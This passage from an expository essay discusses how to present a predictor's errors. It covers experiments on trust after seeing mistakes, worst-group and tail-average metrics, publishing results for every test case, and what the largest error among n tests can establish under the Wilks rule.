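Seeing the model's results lowered the share of people who chose it by 40 percentage points in the student task and by 14 in the airline task. Seeing their own mistakes had no comparable effect. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better than the human, and even these people were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it at work. (In one of the four studies that tested this, the difference was not statistically significant.)

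The participants' estimates suggest that people who saw only the model's results went wrong because nothing had corrected their opinion of their own predictions, even though their opinion of the model had become more accurate. This is less simple than the common summary, that people abandon a good model because it made a mistake. In the student task, a prediction earned a dollar if it was within five percentiles of the truth. Judging by the average payouts, the model's predictions were that close about 18% of the time and the participants' about 14%. People who had seen no results guessed 47% for the model and 37% for themselves. People who had seen only the model's results guessed 28% for the model, which is much closer to the truth, and 33% for themselves, which is still far too high.

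Seeing both sets of results corrected both opinions, but only 23% of the people who saw them chose the model, even though they rated it slightly above themselves (37% compared with 32%). Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people are less tolerant of errors from an algorithm than from a person.

These experiments are limited evidence against the worst-case rule, because the 15 students were drawn at random and the participants therefore saw typical cases. The experiments show that a model's ordinary errors put people off, but they don't compare ordinary errors with extreme ones. If anything, they suggest that typical cases can also damage a good model's reputation when readers expect near-perfection. In the airline task, people who had seen nothing expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got about 6. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*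 (2024), which reviews this research, likewise lists inflated expectations as a possible reason people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it err. If that is the reason, telling readers the average error before they see any case should help, whichever case they then see.

People also reject good advice for other reasons. In a survey experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45% of participants from the general public and 44% of those from the US military academy at West Point did not follow correct advice from an algorithm. The study did not test the effect of seeing errors, and its measure includes people who were confident in their first answer.

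### One bad error, early or late

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the worst-case figure. The researchers asked 364 people to work with a simulated image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images. For most participants, the classifier made exactly one mistake, always a false alarm. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and whether it came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistakes.

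Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. When the single mistake came last, average trust was 3.35 if it was minor and 2.72 if it was serious. The classifier had been right 13 times out of 14 in both groups. One participant wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, a serious mistake at the end lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting the drop was 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant.

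The effects are real but modest, and the statistics are somewhat unreliable. The paper reports a partial η² of 0.04 for severity, for timing and for their combination, but the test statistic for severity implies a value of only about 0.01. Partial η² is the share of the variation in trust that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside; 0.01 is usually called small and 0.06 medium. When the researchers left out the people who saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

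The order of errors had a larger effect in an earlier experiment by Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), reported in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. They analysed data from 111 people who reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label from a simulated classifier. The classifier was right on 19 photographs and wrong on 21. Half of the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. About half had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it.

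Among the people with training, those who saw the errors first trusted the classifier much less on average, although everybody saw the same 40 cases. Of these 27 people, only 8 described a slight rise in trust as the labels improved, and 11 said they did not trust the system at all. One noticed the improvement but wrote that "by then I distrusted" the system's outputs. In the other group, 21 of 28 said their trust began high and then fell, which matches what they had seen. The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the classifier throughout and overestimated its accuracy. The published statistics imply a large effect for the combination of order and expertise (partial η² of about 0.20).

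Errors reduced trust most when they came at the start in one experiment and at the end in the other. The difference may come from the number of errors, since the entomologists saw 21 in a row and Freel's participants saw one. A paper that prints a single worst case shows its readers no run of successes before or after it. Experts are also the most likely to read such a paper. However, the classifier was wrong more than half the time, so the entomologists who lost faith in it early were not obviously mistaken.

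Nourani and colleagues suggest showing users both correct and incorrect examples at the start, so that users are less likely to see an unrepresentative sample first. They did not test this suggestion. They add that designers need to show novices errors and explain them, because novices may not notice errors on their own.

### What people infer from one answer by a language model

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how far one answer from a language model changes people's expectations about other questions. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 standard test tasks. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.

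For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. This counts against the simplest version of the argument for typical cases, in which readers judge the whole model by any failure. People seem to consider whether the two questions are related. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to affect what they expected on metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy did not affect what they expected on arithmetic.

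In the judgements the researchers collected, people reacted more to failures than to successes. The researchers trained a small language model on these judgements to predict when people would revise an estimate, and applied it to 10,000 random pairs of questions. The average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures may be too high, because they are a model's predictions and the researchers had deliberately collected many pairs that were likely to change people's minds.

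Reacting more strongly to failure can be rational, since a good model's failures are more surprising than its successes. But readers should react less to a failure the author chose as the worst than to one they found by chance, and none of these experiments tested whether they do. No group saw a case labelled as the worst of a thousand with the average error printed beside it, which is what readers of a careful paper see. The experiments make it likely that a severe error lowers trust more than a mild one, but they did not measure how much of this effect a good caption would prevent.

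### Prototypes and criticisms

An author can also show typical cases along with a few that the typical ones don't represent. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) presents a method for choosing both kinds, which it calls prototypes and criticisms respectively. It argues that prototypes alone rarely convey what a complex dataset is like.

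The method needs a measure of how similar any two cases are. For each case x, it then compares two averages:

gap(x) = average similarity of x to all the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

The program chooses prototypes so that the similarities among them match those in the full data as closely as possible. It then selects as criticisms the cases where the two differ most, in either direction. Gao (2017), in slides on the paper, describes an additional term that rewards variety among the criticisms.

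A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a test set has 60 scans from one hospital, 30 from a second and 10 from a third, and that two scans have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same hospital and 0 if they don't. With three prototypes, the best match is two scans from the first hospital and one from the second. The gaps are then:

first hospital: 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07

second hospital: 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03

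third hospital: 0.10 − 0 = 0.10

The gap is largest for the third hospital, so the program picks one of that hospital's scans as a criticism. A reader who saw only the prototypes would not have known the third hospital existed.

Criticisms differ from worst cases because the program picks them for being unlike the prototypes, without looking at the predictor's errors. The predictor may handle them well, which would be worth knowing. They also tend to represent a group, such as the ten scans above, whereas the largest error may come from a single damaged scan or a wrong reference answer. But the method will miss a serious failure on an input that looks ordinary, and its choices depend on the measure of similarity, which the author selects.

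Kim and colleagues report that their prototypes and criticisms helped people understand and reason about data in a pilot study. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and the study was about understanding data rather than judging a predictor. Still, it supports the idea that a few well-chosen unusual cases can make typical ones more informative.

### When typical cases all look alike

The obvious objection to showing typical cases is that they reveal little about where an accurate model fails. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, there is an 85% chance that it will classify all of 16 random cases correctly. For a reader undecided between an accuracy of 99% and one of 98%, seeing 16 successes raises the odds in favour of 99% by only about 18%.

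Successes can also mislead people. Vafa and colleagues used their model of human judgement to estimate how well people could predict, from one answer, which other questions a language model would get right. They tested eight language models, all from 2023 or earlier. When false confidence and missed opportunities counted equally, people's expectations matched GPT-4's performance best. When false confidence counted 99 times as much, they matched GPT-4's performance worst, though narrowly, with a score of 0.379 compared with 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. People who saw a strong model succeed expected too much of it on other questions. In one example, a model correctly tracked football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical question.

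Surrogates and segmentation models are hardly ever exactly right, so even their median case has an error whose form the reader can see. For example, the graininess of the flow fields mentioned earlier is visible in an ordinary prediction. Part of the objection rests on treating every prediction as simply right or wrong, which doesn't fit these models. For image generators, a random set of samples will also reveal a serious defect such as producing nearly the same face again and again.

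When a model is usually right, authors can show typical failures. They can state the accuracy, show a few random cases, and then show a few cases drawn at random from the failures, labeled as such. Readers then see how the model usually fails, rather than its strangest failure. The bird-classifier study described earlier did something like this when it drew random examples from the most common confusions.

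Some evidence suggests that people can use this kind of information. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) looked for sizeable groups of questions on which a language model often fails, and taught people about these patterns. The lessons helped people anticipate the model's errors but did not improve the accuracy that people and model achieved together. Stringham and colleagues also conclude that automatic methods for finding such patterns need to improve.

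These additions answer the charge that typical cases are uninformative, but a handful of pictures still can't show how rare failures are. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an author would have to show 299 random cases with no failures. That is too many for a figure, and it would be better to report the failure rate as a number.

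## The argument for reporting the whole distribution of errors

A failure rate leaves out how large the failures are and which cases they affect. Researchers who take the third position want authors to describe the whole distribution of errors and publish the result for every test case, so readers can look up the cases that matter to them.

Reporting the whole distribution of errors removes much of the dispute between the other two positions. An author who publishes all 1,000 errors has also published the worst and the median, so readers don't have to trust the author's selection. But few people will read 1,000 numbers, so authors still need summaries, all of which leave something out.

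### Quantiles, tail averages and worst groups

If an author sorts 1,000 errors from smallest to largest, the 0.95 quantile is the 950th. In general,

q(p) = the smallest error e such that at least a share p of the cases have errors of e or less

The tail average, also known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the mean error among the worst cases. If e₁ is the largest of n errors, e₂ the next largest and so on, then

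tail average = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k, where k = (1 − p) × n

For the worst 5% of 1,000 cases, k is 50. The tail average ranges from the observed worst case, when k is 1, to the ordinary mean, when k is 1,000.

For worst-group accuracy, the author first divides the test cases into groups, such as one for each hospital, and then reports the lowest accuracy among them:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g / cases in g)

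The invented predictor from the first section has lognormal errors with a median of 1%. On a bell curve, 95% of values lie below 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

0.95 quantile = 1% × exp(0.843 × 1.645) ≈ 4%

average of the worst 5% = 1.43% × 0.211 / 0.05 ≈ 6%

In the second line, 1.43% is the mean error and 0.211 is the share of the total error that comes from the worst 5% of cases (50 cases).

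Worst-group accuracy also needs a definition of a correct prediction. Suppose any error above 4% counts as a failure, and 50 of 1,000 predictions fail, so overall accuracy is 95%. One hospital supplied 900 of the cases and another supplied 100. If the failures are spread across the hospitals in proportion to their cases, accuracy is 95% at both, but if they all come from the second hospital, its accuracy is 50%.

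| Summary | Value | What could change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4% | How the total error is divided among the 1,000 cases |
| 0.95 quantile | 4% | The sizes of the 50 largest errors, if they stay above 4% |
| Average of the worst 5% | 6% | How the error is divided among those 50 cases, and which hospital they come from |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% to 95%, depending on where the failures fall | The sizes of the failures, and results in the better group |

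The quantile and the tail average can each miss large errors. If the 50 largest errors were all 100%, the 0.95 quantile would still be 4%, while the tail average would rise to 100%. If instead 49 of them were 4% and the other were 104%, the tail average would stay at 6%. The quantile, the tail average and the largest error are therefore worth reporting together.

The tail average is also much steadier than the largest error. In repeated tests of this predictor on fresh sets of 1,000 cases, the tail average would usually fall between 5% and 7%, but the largest error would vary from about 10% to 30%.

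For a classifier scored only as right or wrong, quantiles and tail averages of the error give no information beyond the accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the 0.95 quantile of the error is zero, and the worst 5% of cases have a failure rate of 20%, which is 1% divided by 5%. Breaking the results down by group is more useful for such a classifier.

### Groups that an average hides

The best-known evidence for looking at groups comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes hidden stratification, in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case. A model can do badly on one kind while its overall score stays high, and nobody notices because nobody labelled that kind separately.

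Their main example is a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the X-ray showed a drain. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

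About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. A typical case would probably have shown a drain, and a worst case might have shown a collapsed lung without a drain that the model missed, but neither image would have revealed the pattern.

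The group a predictor does worst on isn't always the most important one. In a set of bone X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

In the same year, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied groups they had defined in advance. They looked for a misleading clue in the data and made one group for each combination of clue and correct answer. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, the task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the clue was gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. A standard network was right on 94.8% of test photographs overall but on only 41.1% in its worst group.

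More recent work describes similar gaps in language models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts and forms of language that are rare in training data. In one study it cites, open-source models failed to predict about 60% of the rare diseases in a set of patients, even when the prompt included the relevant signs. In another, models often failed on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they reliably solved in standardised English.

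All of this depends on somebody thinking of the right groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list written in advance protects only against the failures its author foresaw, and that someone reviewing errors may miss a rare pattern. Records may also lack the information needed to define the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on medical imaging, addresses such cases and notes that important failures do not always match the information developers do have.

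The tail average offers some protection without requiring anyone to name groups. The worst 50 of the invented predictor's 1,000 cases average 6% error, so no group of 50 or more cases can have a higher average, however the group is defined. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops a related measure, the worst average performance over all groups of a given size that a chosen set of attributes can define. The paper also estimates how small a group can be before good performance is no longer guaranteed. The simple bound from the tail average is cautious, because a real group will rarely consist of exactly the worst cases. It is also weaker for small groups, rising to about 10% for a group of ten cases.

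Chance alone can also give a small group a low score. Suppose the 1,000 cases fall into 20 groups of 50 and the true accuracy is 95% in every group. There is still a 54% chance that at least one group will score 88% or lower. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that a hip-fracture model found 98.1% of fractures overall and 90.0% of subtle ones, but the second figure comes from 38 fractures, of which the model missed about four. The difference was statistically significant, but the true rate for subtle fractures could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. An author who reports a worst-group score should therefore also give the group's size and the number of groups examined.

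### Publishing the result for every case

If authors can't foresee every group that will matter, they can publish the results and let other people define the groups. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues proposed this in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (*Science*, 2023), asking researchers to break down performance by features likely to affect it and to release every recorded result for every test case, along with the case's labels. They argue that if nobody has labelled the relevant features, other researchers can add the labels later as long as the test data are available.

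One of their examples is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In another, an AI system was better overall at breast cancer screening than six radiologists, but it missed some cancers that all six had found. The overall comparison did not show these misses, which matter to a hospital deciding whether to use the system instead of radiologists or alongside them.

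Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Work from 2026 suggests that full reporting is still uncommon, although it doesn't repeat that count. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) observes that evaluators still routinely discard case-level results after computing an average. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, also describe case-level data as rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Of the results they checked, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

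Tools for sharing evaluation results have improved more than the practice of sharing them. Batzner and colleagues created a common format for these results, with an optional file for individual cases, and a public database that covers more than 22,000 models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items.

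These archives already let researchers find problems that averages hide. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project that publishes its case-level results, on three models and compared the scores case by case. On one benchmark, the original and new runs had no test cases in common, even though both followed the same procedure. On another, the Pythia language models' original answers were blank and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers, some of which earned points. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) made a similar comparison with HELM and found close agreement on some benchmarks, including a set of school mathematics problems, but substantial disagreement on others.

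OpenEval also examines a test of simple deduction. A typical question states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the questions were grouped by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animals they tend to name, and not only on deduction.

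Publishing every test case can expose private patient data, and developers may train future models on the published questions, which would make the test useless. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends delayed release or restricted access where this is a risk. An author could also withhold the questions and publish each score with an anonymous case number, which would at least show the distribution. Researchers who build physics surrogates have little excuse for withholding errors, because they can simulate new test cases and a list of 1,000 errors takes up almost no space.

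Incentives may be a bigger obstacle. Burnell and colleagues say many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish follow-up analyses first. In a Santa Fe Institute article, Melanie Mitchell, one of Burnell's co-authors, acknowledges that the proposals are only a start, because so much AI development happens at companies that academic publishing rules don't cover. Reuel and colleagues found some support for this concern when they looked at cases where both a developer and an outside group had reported a score. The outside groups supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

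### Training for the tail

Once researchers measure the tail, they can train models to improve it, often at some cost to the average. Sagawa and colleagues did this by changing what training minimises, from the average loss over all examples to the average loss in the worst group:

worst-group loss = maximum over groups g of (average loss in g)

With standard settings, this helped on only one of three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, so almost no training error was left to reduce in any group. Worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs stayed at 41.1%. The results changed when the researchers stopped training before the networks could fit everything.

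| Task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Worst-group training, stopped early: average | Worst-group training, stopped early: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds or landbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy in the worst groups rose by 12 to 47 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by one to four. The size of that fall depends on the method. On the bird task, a strong penalty on large network weights gave 84.6% accuracy in the worst group, nearly as high as early stopping, and 96.6% on average.

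These tasks all had a known misleading clue, which the researchers had created in the bird images by choosing the backgrounds. Results on medical data have been less encouraging. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several methods on groups of patients, and none consistently did better than ordinary training on all the data. Some groups were so small that the comparison may have missed real differences.

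For surrogates, researchers can run more simulations of the difficult cases. *Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues, 2026) presents OGAS, a method for surrogates that predict how fluids and chemical patterns evolve. Researchers usually choose the settings of each training simulation at random. OGAS trains a second network alongside the surrogate to propose settings on which the surrogate currently does badly, and mixes these with random ones. The total number of simulations stays at 10,000.

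The researchers tried it on three equations and three network designs. On average, the main version reduced the largest error by a factor of 1.64 and the 0.99 quantile by a factor of 1.42, while the mean error rose by about 3%. If the invented predictor changed by the same proportions, its 0.99 quantile would fall from 7% to 5% and its mean would rise from 1.43% to 1.47%. Most users would probably accept that. But the change in mean error ranged from a decrease of about 11% to an increase of 19% across individual settings.

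The increases were concentrated in the two smaller designs. The largest, with 184 million parameters, generally kept the improvement in the tail and also improved the mean. This suggests that the trade-off comes partly from limited capacity, since a small network that uses more of its capacity for difficult cases has less left for easy ones.

The mean also depends on which cases are in the test set. Cesar and colleagues tested on settings spread evenly over the range, which slightly favours a surrogate trained on random settings. When they drew test cases from OGAS's own generator, OGAS also had a clearly lower mean error, but they acknowledge that this test is biased towards OGAS. For a user who expects mostly difficult inputs, a surrogate trained for the tail might therefore be better on average too.

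OGAS succeeded where Wade and Teferra's attempt to give difficult cases more weight had failed, perhaps because OGAS generates new samples, while they reweighted a few hundred fixed ones.

### What the numbers leave out

Like an average, a distribution shows how large the errors are but not what kind they are. Suppose a scan shows tumour tissue with a total area of 100 square millimetres, and a model marks 72 of them and no healthy tissue. The Dice score is 2 × 72 / (72 + 100), or about 0.84. The model may have drawn the edge of one tumour slightly too far in, or it may have missed a second, smaller tumour. A doctor would consider these very different mistakes, but they have the same score and place in the distribution.

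More measurements, such as a count of missed tumours, can help only if somebody knows what to measure. Oakden-Rayner's team found the chest-drain problem because a radiologist looked at the images. The radiologist could have used a published list of errors to choose which images to look at, but would still have had to work out what to look for.

Another concern is that readers may remember a striking picture and forget the statistics beside it. This is plausible because the 2017 reading-comprehension failures lost their context as other papers repeated them. Freel's experiment on serious mistakes also supports it, but the experiment measured trust immediately afterwards rather than later memory. If the concern is justified, leaving pictures out won't solve the problem, because readers will find or invent their own examples. It would be better to choose the pictures carefully and attach the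 statistics to them.

### Examples labelled with their rank

One compromise is to show individual cases and state where each falls in the distribution. A caption for the invented predictor might read: "Error 4.0%, 50th largest of 1,000. Median 1.0%, mean 1.4%, largest 15%." Readers can see from this caption how the case compares with the rest, which they could not from "worst of 1,000 cases".

The percentile scans in *HippoMamba* and the combined figure in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* already come close to this. An author could go further by showing the cases at the median, the 0.95 quantile and the 0.99 quantile together with the case that has the largest error. For the invented predictor, these errors would be 1%, 4%, 7% and 15%. Readers could then see how the predictions get worse, for example whether a temperature peak gradually flattens or suddenly disappears.

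The author should choose these ranks before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards would be another way to cherry-pick. The caption should also state the error measure, because a case can rank near the middle by average error and near the top by error at a single sensor. If a classifier's predictions are scored only as right or wrong, too many cases tie for a ranking to be useful, so the randomly drawn failures suggested earlier are a better choice.

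## What the largest error among n test cases measures

The caption suggested above for the invented predictor gives both the largest error, 15%, and the number of test cases, 1,000. Readers need both numbers because the largest error depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. The same predictor would typically have a largest error of about 8% on 100 test cases and about 25% on 10,000.

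### An upper bound on a quantile

Suppose that the test cases are independent draws from the cases the model will meet in use, and that nobody used them to choose or tune the model. Let q be a share of all cases, such as 0.95, and let Q be the q quantile of their errors. Then

chance that one case has an error below Q = q

chance that all n cases do = q × q × … × q = qⁿ

chance that the largest of the n errors exceeds Q = 1 − qⁿ

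The last line holds because the largest error is below Q only if every error is. The distribution of errors can have any shape.

With q = 0.95 and n = 59, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or 95.2%. With 58 cases it is 94.9%, so 59 is the smallest number that gives at least 95% confidence. Engineers call this the Wilks rule, after the statistician S. S. Wilks, who published the method in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Engineers run a slow simulation of a reactor 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and compare the largest result, such as a peak temperature, with the safety limit. If that result is within the limit, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible runs would be. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational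 tools* attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. The same claim for the 0.99 quantile at 99% confidence needs 459 runs.

The formula also works in reverse. Since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05, the largest of 1,000 errors exceeds the 0.997 quantile with 95% confidence. At most about 0.3% of future cases should then have a larger error, which is still many cases if millions of people use the model. The largest observed error is thus an upper confidence bound on a quantile, not the true worst case, and the formula doesn't limit how large the errors in the remaining 0.3% can be.

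Using 95% for both the quantile and the confidence level is a convention. Pál and Makai (2013) point out in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* that the same 59 runs support infinitely many other statements, for example that the largest result exceeds the 0.98 quantile with 70% confidence.

The largest of 59 errors is usually much too high an estimate of the 0.95 quantile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tried the rule on a standard bell curve, where the true value is 1.645, and got 2.313, about 41% more. For the invented predictor, the largest of 59 errors would typically be 7%, while the true 0.95 quantile is 4%.

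With more test cases, an author can bound the 0.95 quantile with an error smaller than the largest. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general formula for the lowest-ranked error that still bounds the quantile with the required confidence. Among 93 cases it is the second largest, and among 1,000 it is the 39th largest. For the invented predictor, the 39th largest error would typically be about 4.4%, far closer to the true quantile than the worst case's 15%, so an author with 1,000 errors has no reason to use the largest as the bound.

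All of this assumes the cases are independent. If a test set has ten nearly identical scans from each of 100 patients, its largest error behaves more like the largest of 100 than of 1,000, so the confidence is lower. The confidence also covers only one error measure at a time. Pál and Makai drew 100 random cases with two outputs, each with its own permitted range. With 95% confidence, at least 93.8% of all cases would be within range on either output alone, but the bound for both outputs together was only 91.1%.

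### Larger tests find larger errors

The table applies the formula to the invented predictor. The third column gives the range in which the largest error would fall for 95 of 100 test sets of that size.

| Test cases | Typical largest error | Range in 95 of 100 test sets | Quantile exceeded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 7% | 4% to 17% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 8% | 5% to 19% | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15% | 10% to 30% | 0.997 |
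| 10,000 | 25% | 17% to 47% | 0.9997 |

How fast the largest error grows with n depends on the tail of the error distribution. The lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so the largest error keeps growing as more cases are tested. If the errors were spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the largest of 100 would already be close to 2%, and more testing would hardly change it.

This makes it hard to compare worst cases between papers. Suppose someone improves the invented predictor so that every error falls by a fifth, and then tests it on 10,000 cases. The largest error will typically be 20%. A reader who compares this with the old model's 15% on 1,000 cases will conclude that the model got worse. A fair comparison needs the same number of cases at least, and preferably the same cases. (Testing a new model only on the case that was worst for the old one would be unfair in a different way.)

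Readers can guard against an author who tests fewer cases to get a smaller worst case, but only if the author states n.

### A second test set gives a different worst case

Pál and Makai's main complaint about the Wilks rule is that its result is not repeatable. They drew 59 numbers from a lognormal distribution, recorded the largest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The maxima varied by a factor of six, from 22 to 132, but the rule still worked as intended. The true 0.95 quantile was about 28, and 940 of the maxima exceeded it, close to the 952 that the formula predicts.

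If two people test the same model on separate test sets of equal size, the second will find a larger worst case half the time. More generally, if the first test has n cases and the second has m, every one of the n + m cases is equally likely to have the largest error, so

chance that the second test finds a larger worst case = m / (n + m)

Someone who repeats a test of 1,000 cases with 10,000 new ones has a 91% chance of finding a larger error. Finding one would not be evidence that whoever ran the first test had hidden anything or that the model had got worse. Once the first result is known, the chance depends on how large that error happened to be. The largest number in Pál and Makai's first sample was 45, which was rather high, and only 234 of the 1,000 later maxima exceeded it.

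About half the time, a regulator that repeats a nuclear operator's analysis will find a smaller safety margin than the operator reported, which can be awkward for the operator.

Pál and Makai also invented a device with 2,500 possible states, of which 25 break a safety limit and one breaks it far more severely than the rest. They ran 100 tests of 59 random states each. In 55 of the tests no state broke the limit, and only 5 tests included the worst state. With about 460 states per test, only one test missed every violation, but 73 still missed the worst state. (By the formula, about 83 should have missed it, so these tests were somewhat lucky.)

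They describe the 55 clean tests as false conclusions that the device is safe. This is a fair criticism of how people use the Wilks rule but not of the rule itself, since 99% of the states were safe and the rule guarantees only 95%. Detecting a 1% failure rate reliably requires a larger test.

A proposed alternative is to count the runs that stay within a set limit instead of looking at the largest result. With 100 runs, at least 99 must stay within the limit to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of all runs would. The count gives an operator a direct measure of how often the device is safe, but somebody must first choose the limit, and the count doesn't show how far a bad run exceeds it.

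### Random devices and searched devices

A random test can't show how far the observed worst case falls short of the true one, but a search can establish a minimum for that gap. The most thorough comparison of the two methods is Roy and colleagues' study of simulated optical devices with 32 settings each, described earlier. It uses 120 networks, trained on four physics tasks, such as predicting flow in a box with a moving lid, using six training methods per task and five random seeds per method.

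The study varies the hardware and not the test inputs, so its "worst case" is the device with the highest average error. The ratios below don't measure how far the error on the worst of 1,000 test images falls short of the error on the worst possible image.

The researchers searched for bad devices with several methods, including some that follow the gradient of the error and some that only try out settings. Each search chose its device using 64 inputs, and the researchers scored that device on the remaining inputs. They both chose and scored the worst random device on those remaining inputs, which favoured random testing.

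For all 120 networks, the search still found a device with a larger error than any of the random devices. The error on that device was 1.08 to 3.10 times the largest error on 200 random devices, with a median of 1.79, and 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest on 1,000, with a median of 1.63. One network for the moving-lid task had an error of 0.58% on the device as designed, at most 0.85% on 200 random devices, at most 1.0% on 1,000, and 2.64% on the device the search found.

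The search tried 16,256 devices, many more than 1,000, so Roy and colleagues also gave random testing that many devices on 24 of the networks. The searched error was 1.21 to 2.26 times the error of the worst device that random testing picked out. Setting every value at random to one end of its range worked better than drawing it from the whole range, and came within 10% of the searched error for 8 of the 24 networks. For four networks they drew 100,000 random devices, which did not reach the searched error either, as described earlier.

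The result was less uniform when the researchers also varied the small random manufacturing flaws that real devices have in every pixel. The main comparison had used one fixed pattern of flaws. The researchers then tested the searched settings with 20 new patterns and compared the average error with the largest error among 200 random devices, each with its own pattern. The average error was at least as large as the largest random-device error for 116 networks. For the other four, it was between 0.67 and just below 1 times that error.

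All four exceptions were networks for the moving-lid task, trained partly on devices found by search. For these networks, the flaws mattered about as much as the settings, and a setting that was bad with one pattern of flaws wasn't reliably bad with others. A second search, which averaged over eight patterns, failed on the same four networks. A worst case found by search can therefore be specific to conditions the search held fixed.

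Random testing falls short mainly because there are so many settings. Suppose that each of D settings contributes its own error, which ranges evenly from −g to +g. The worst device has every setting at its bad end, so its error is D × g above the average. In a random device, the contributions mostly cancel, and the worst of N random devices is only about g × √(2D ln N / 3) above the average. Dividing one by the other gives

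worst possible excess ÷ worst excess among N random devices ≈ √(3D / (2 ln N))

For 32 settings, the formula gives a ratio of 3.0 with 200 devices and 2.6 with 1,000. With a million devices the ratio would still be 1.9, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of devices. Roy and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition, and several of their networks had larger ratios than it predicts.

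Engineering judgement might not have found these devices either. For many networks, the device the search found was sharp and well aligned, close to what an engineer would call good. The networks had trained on imperfect devices and may have come to depend on the imperfections, though the study doesn't establish this.

### What each kind of test can establish

Roy and colleagues conclude that random testing estimates how often errors exceed a threshold, while search gives a lower bound on the largest possible error. They recommend doing both. Their heat-exchanger task shows why, since it let them compare the search with the Wilks rule.

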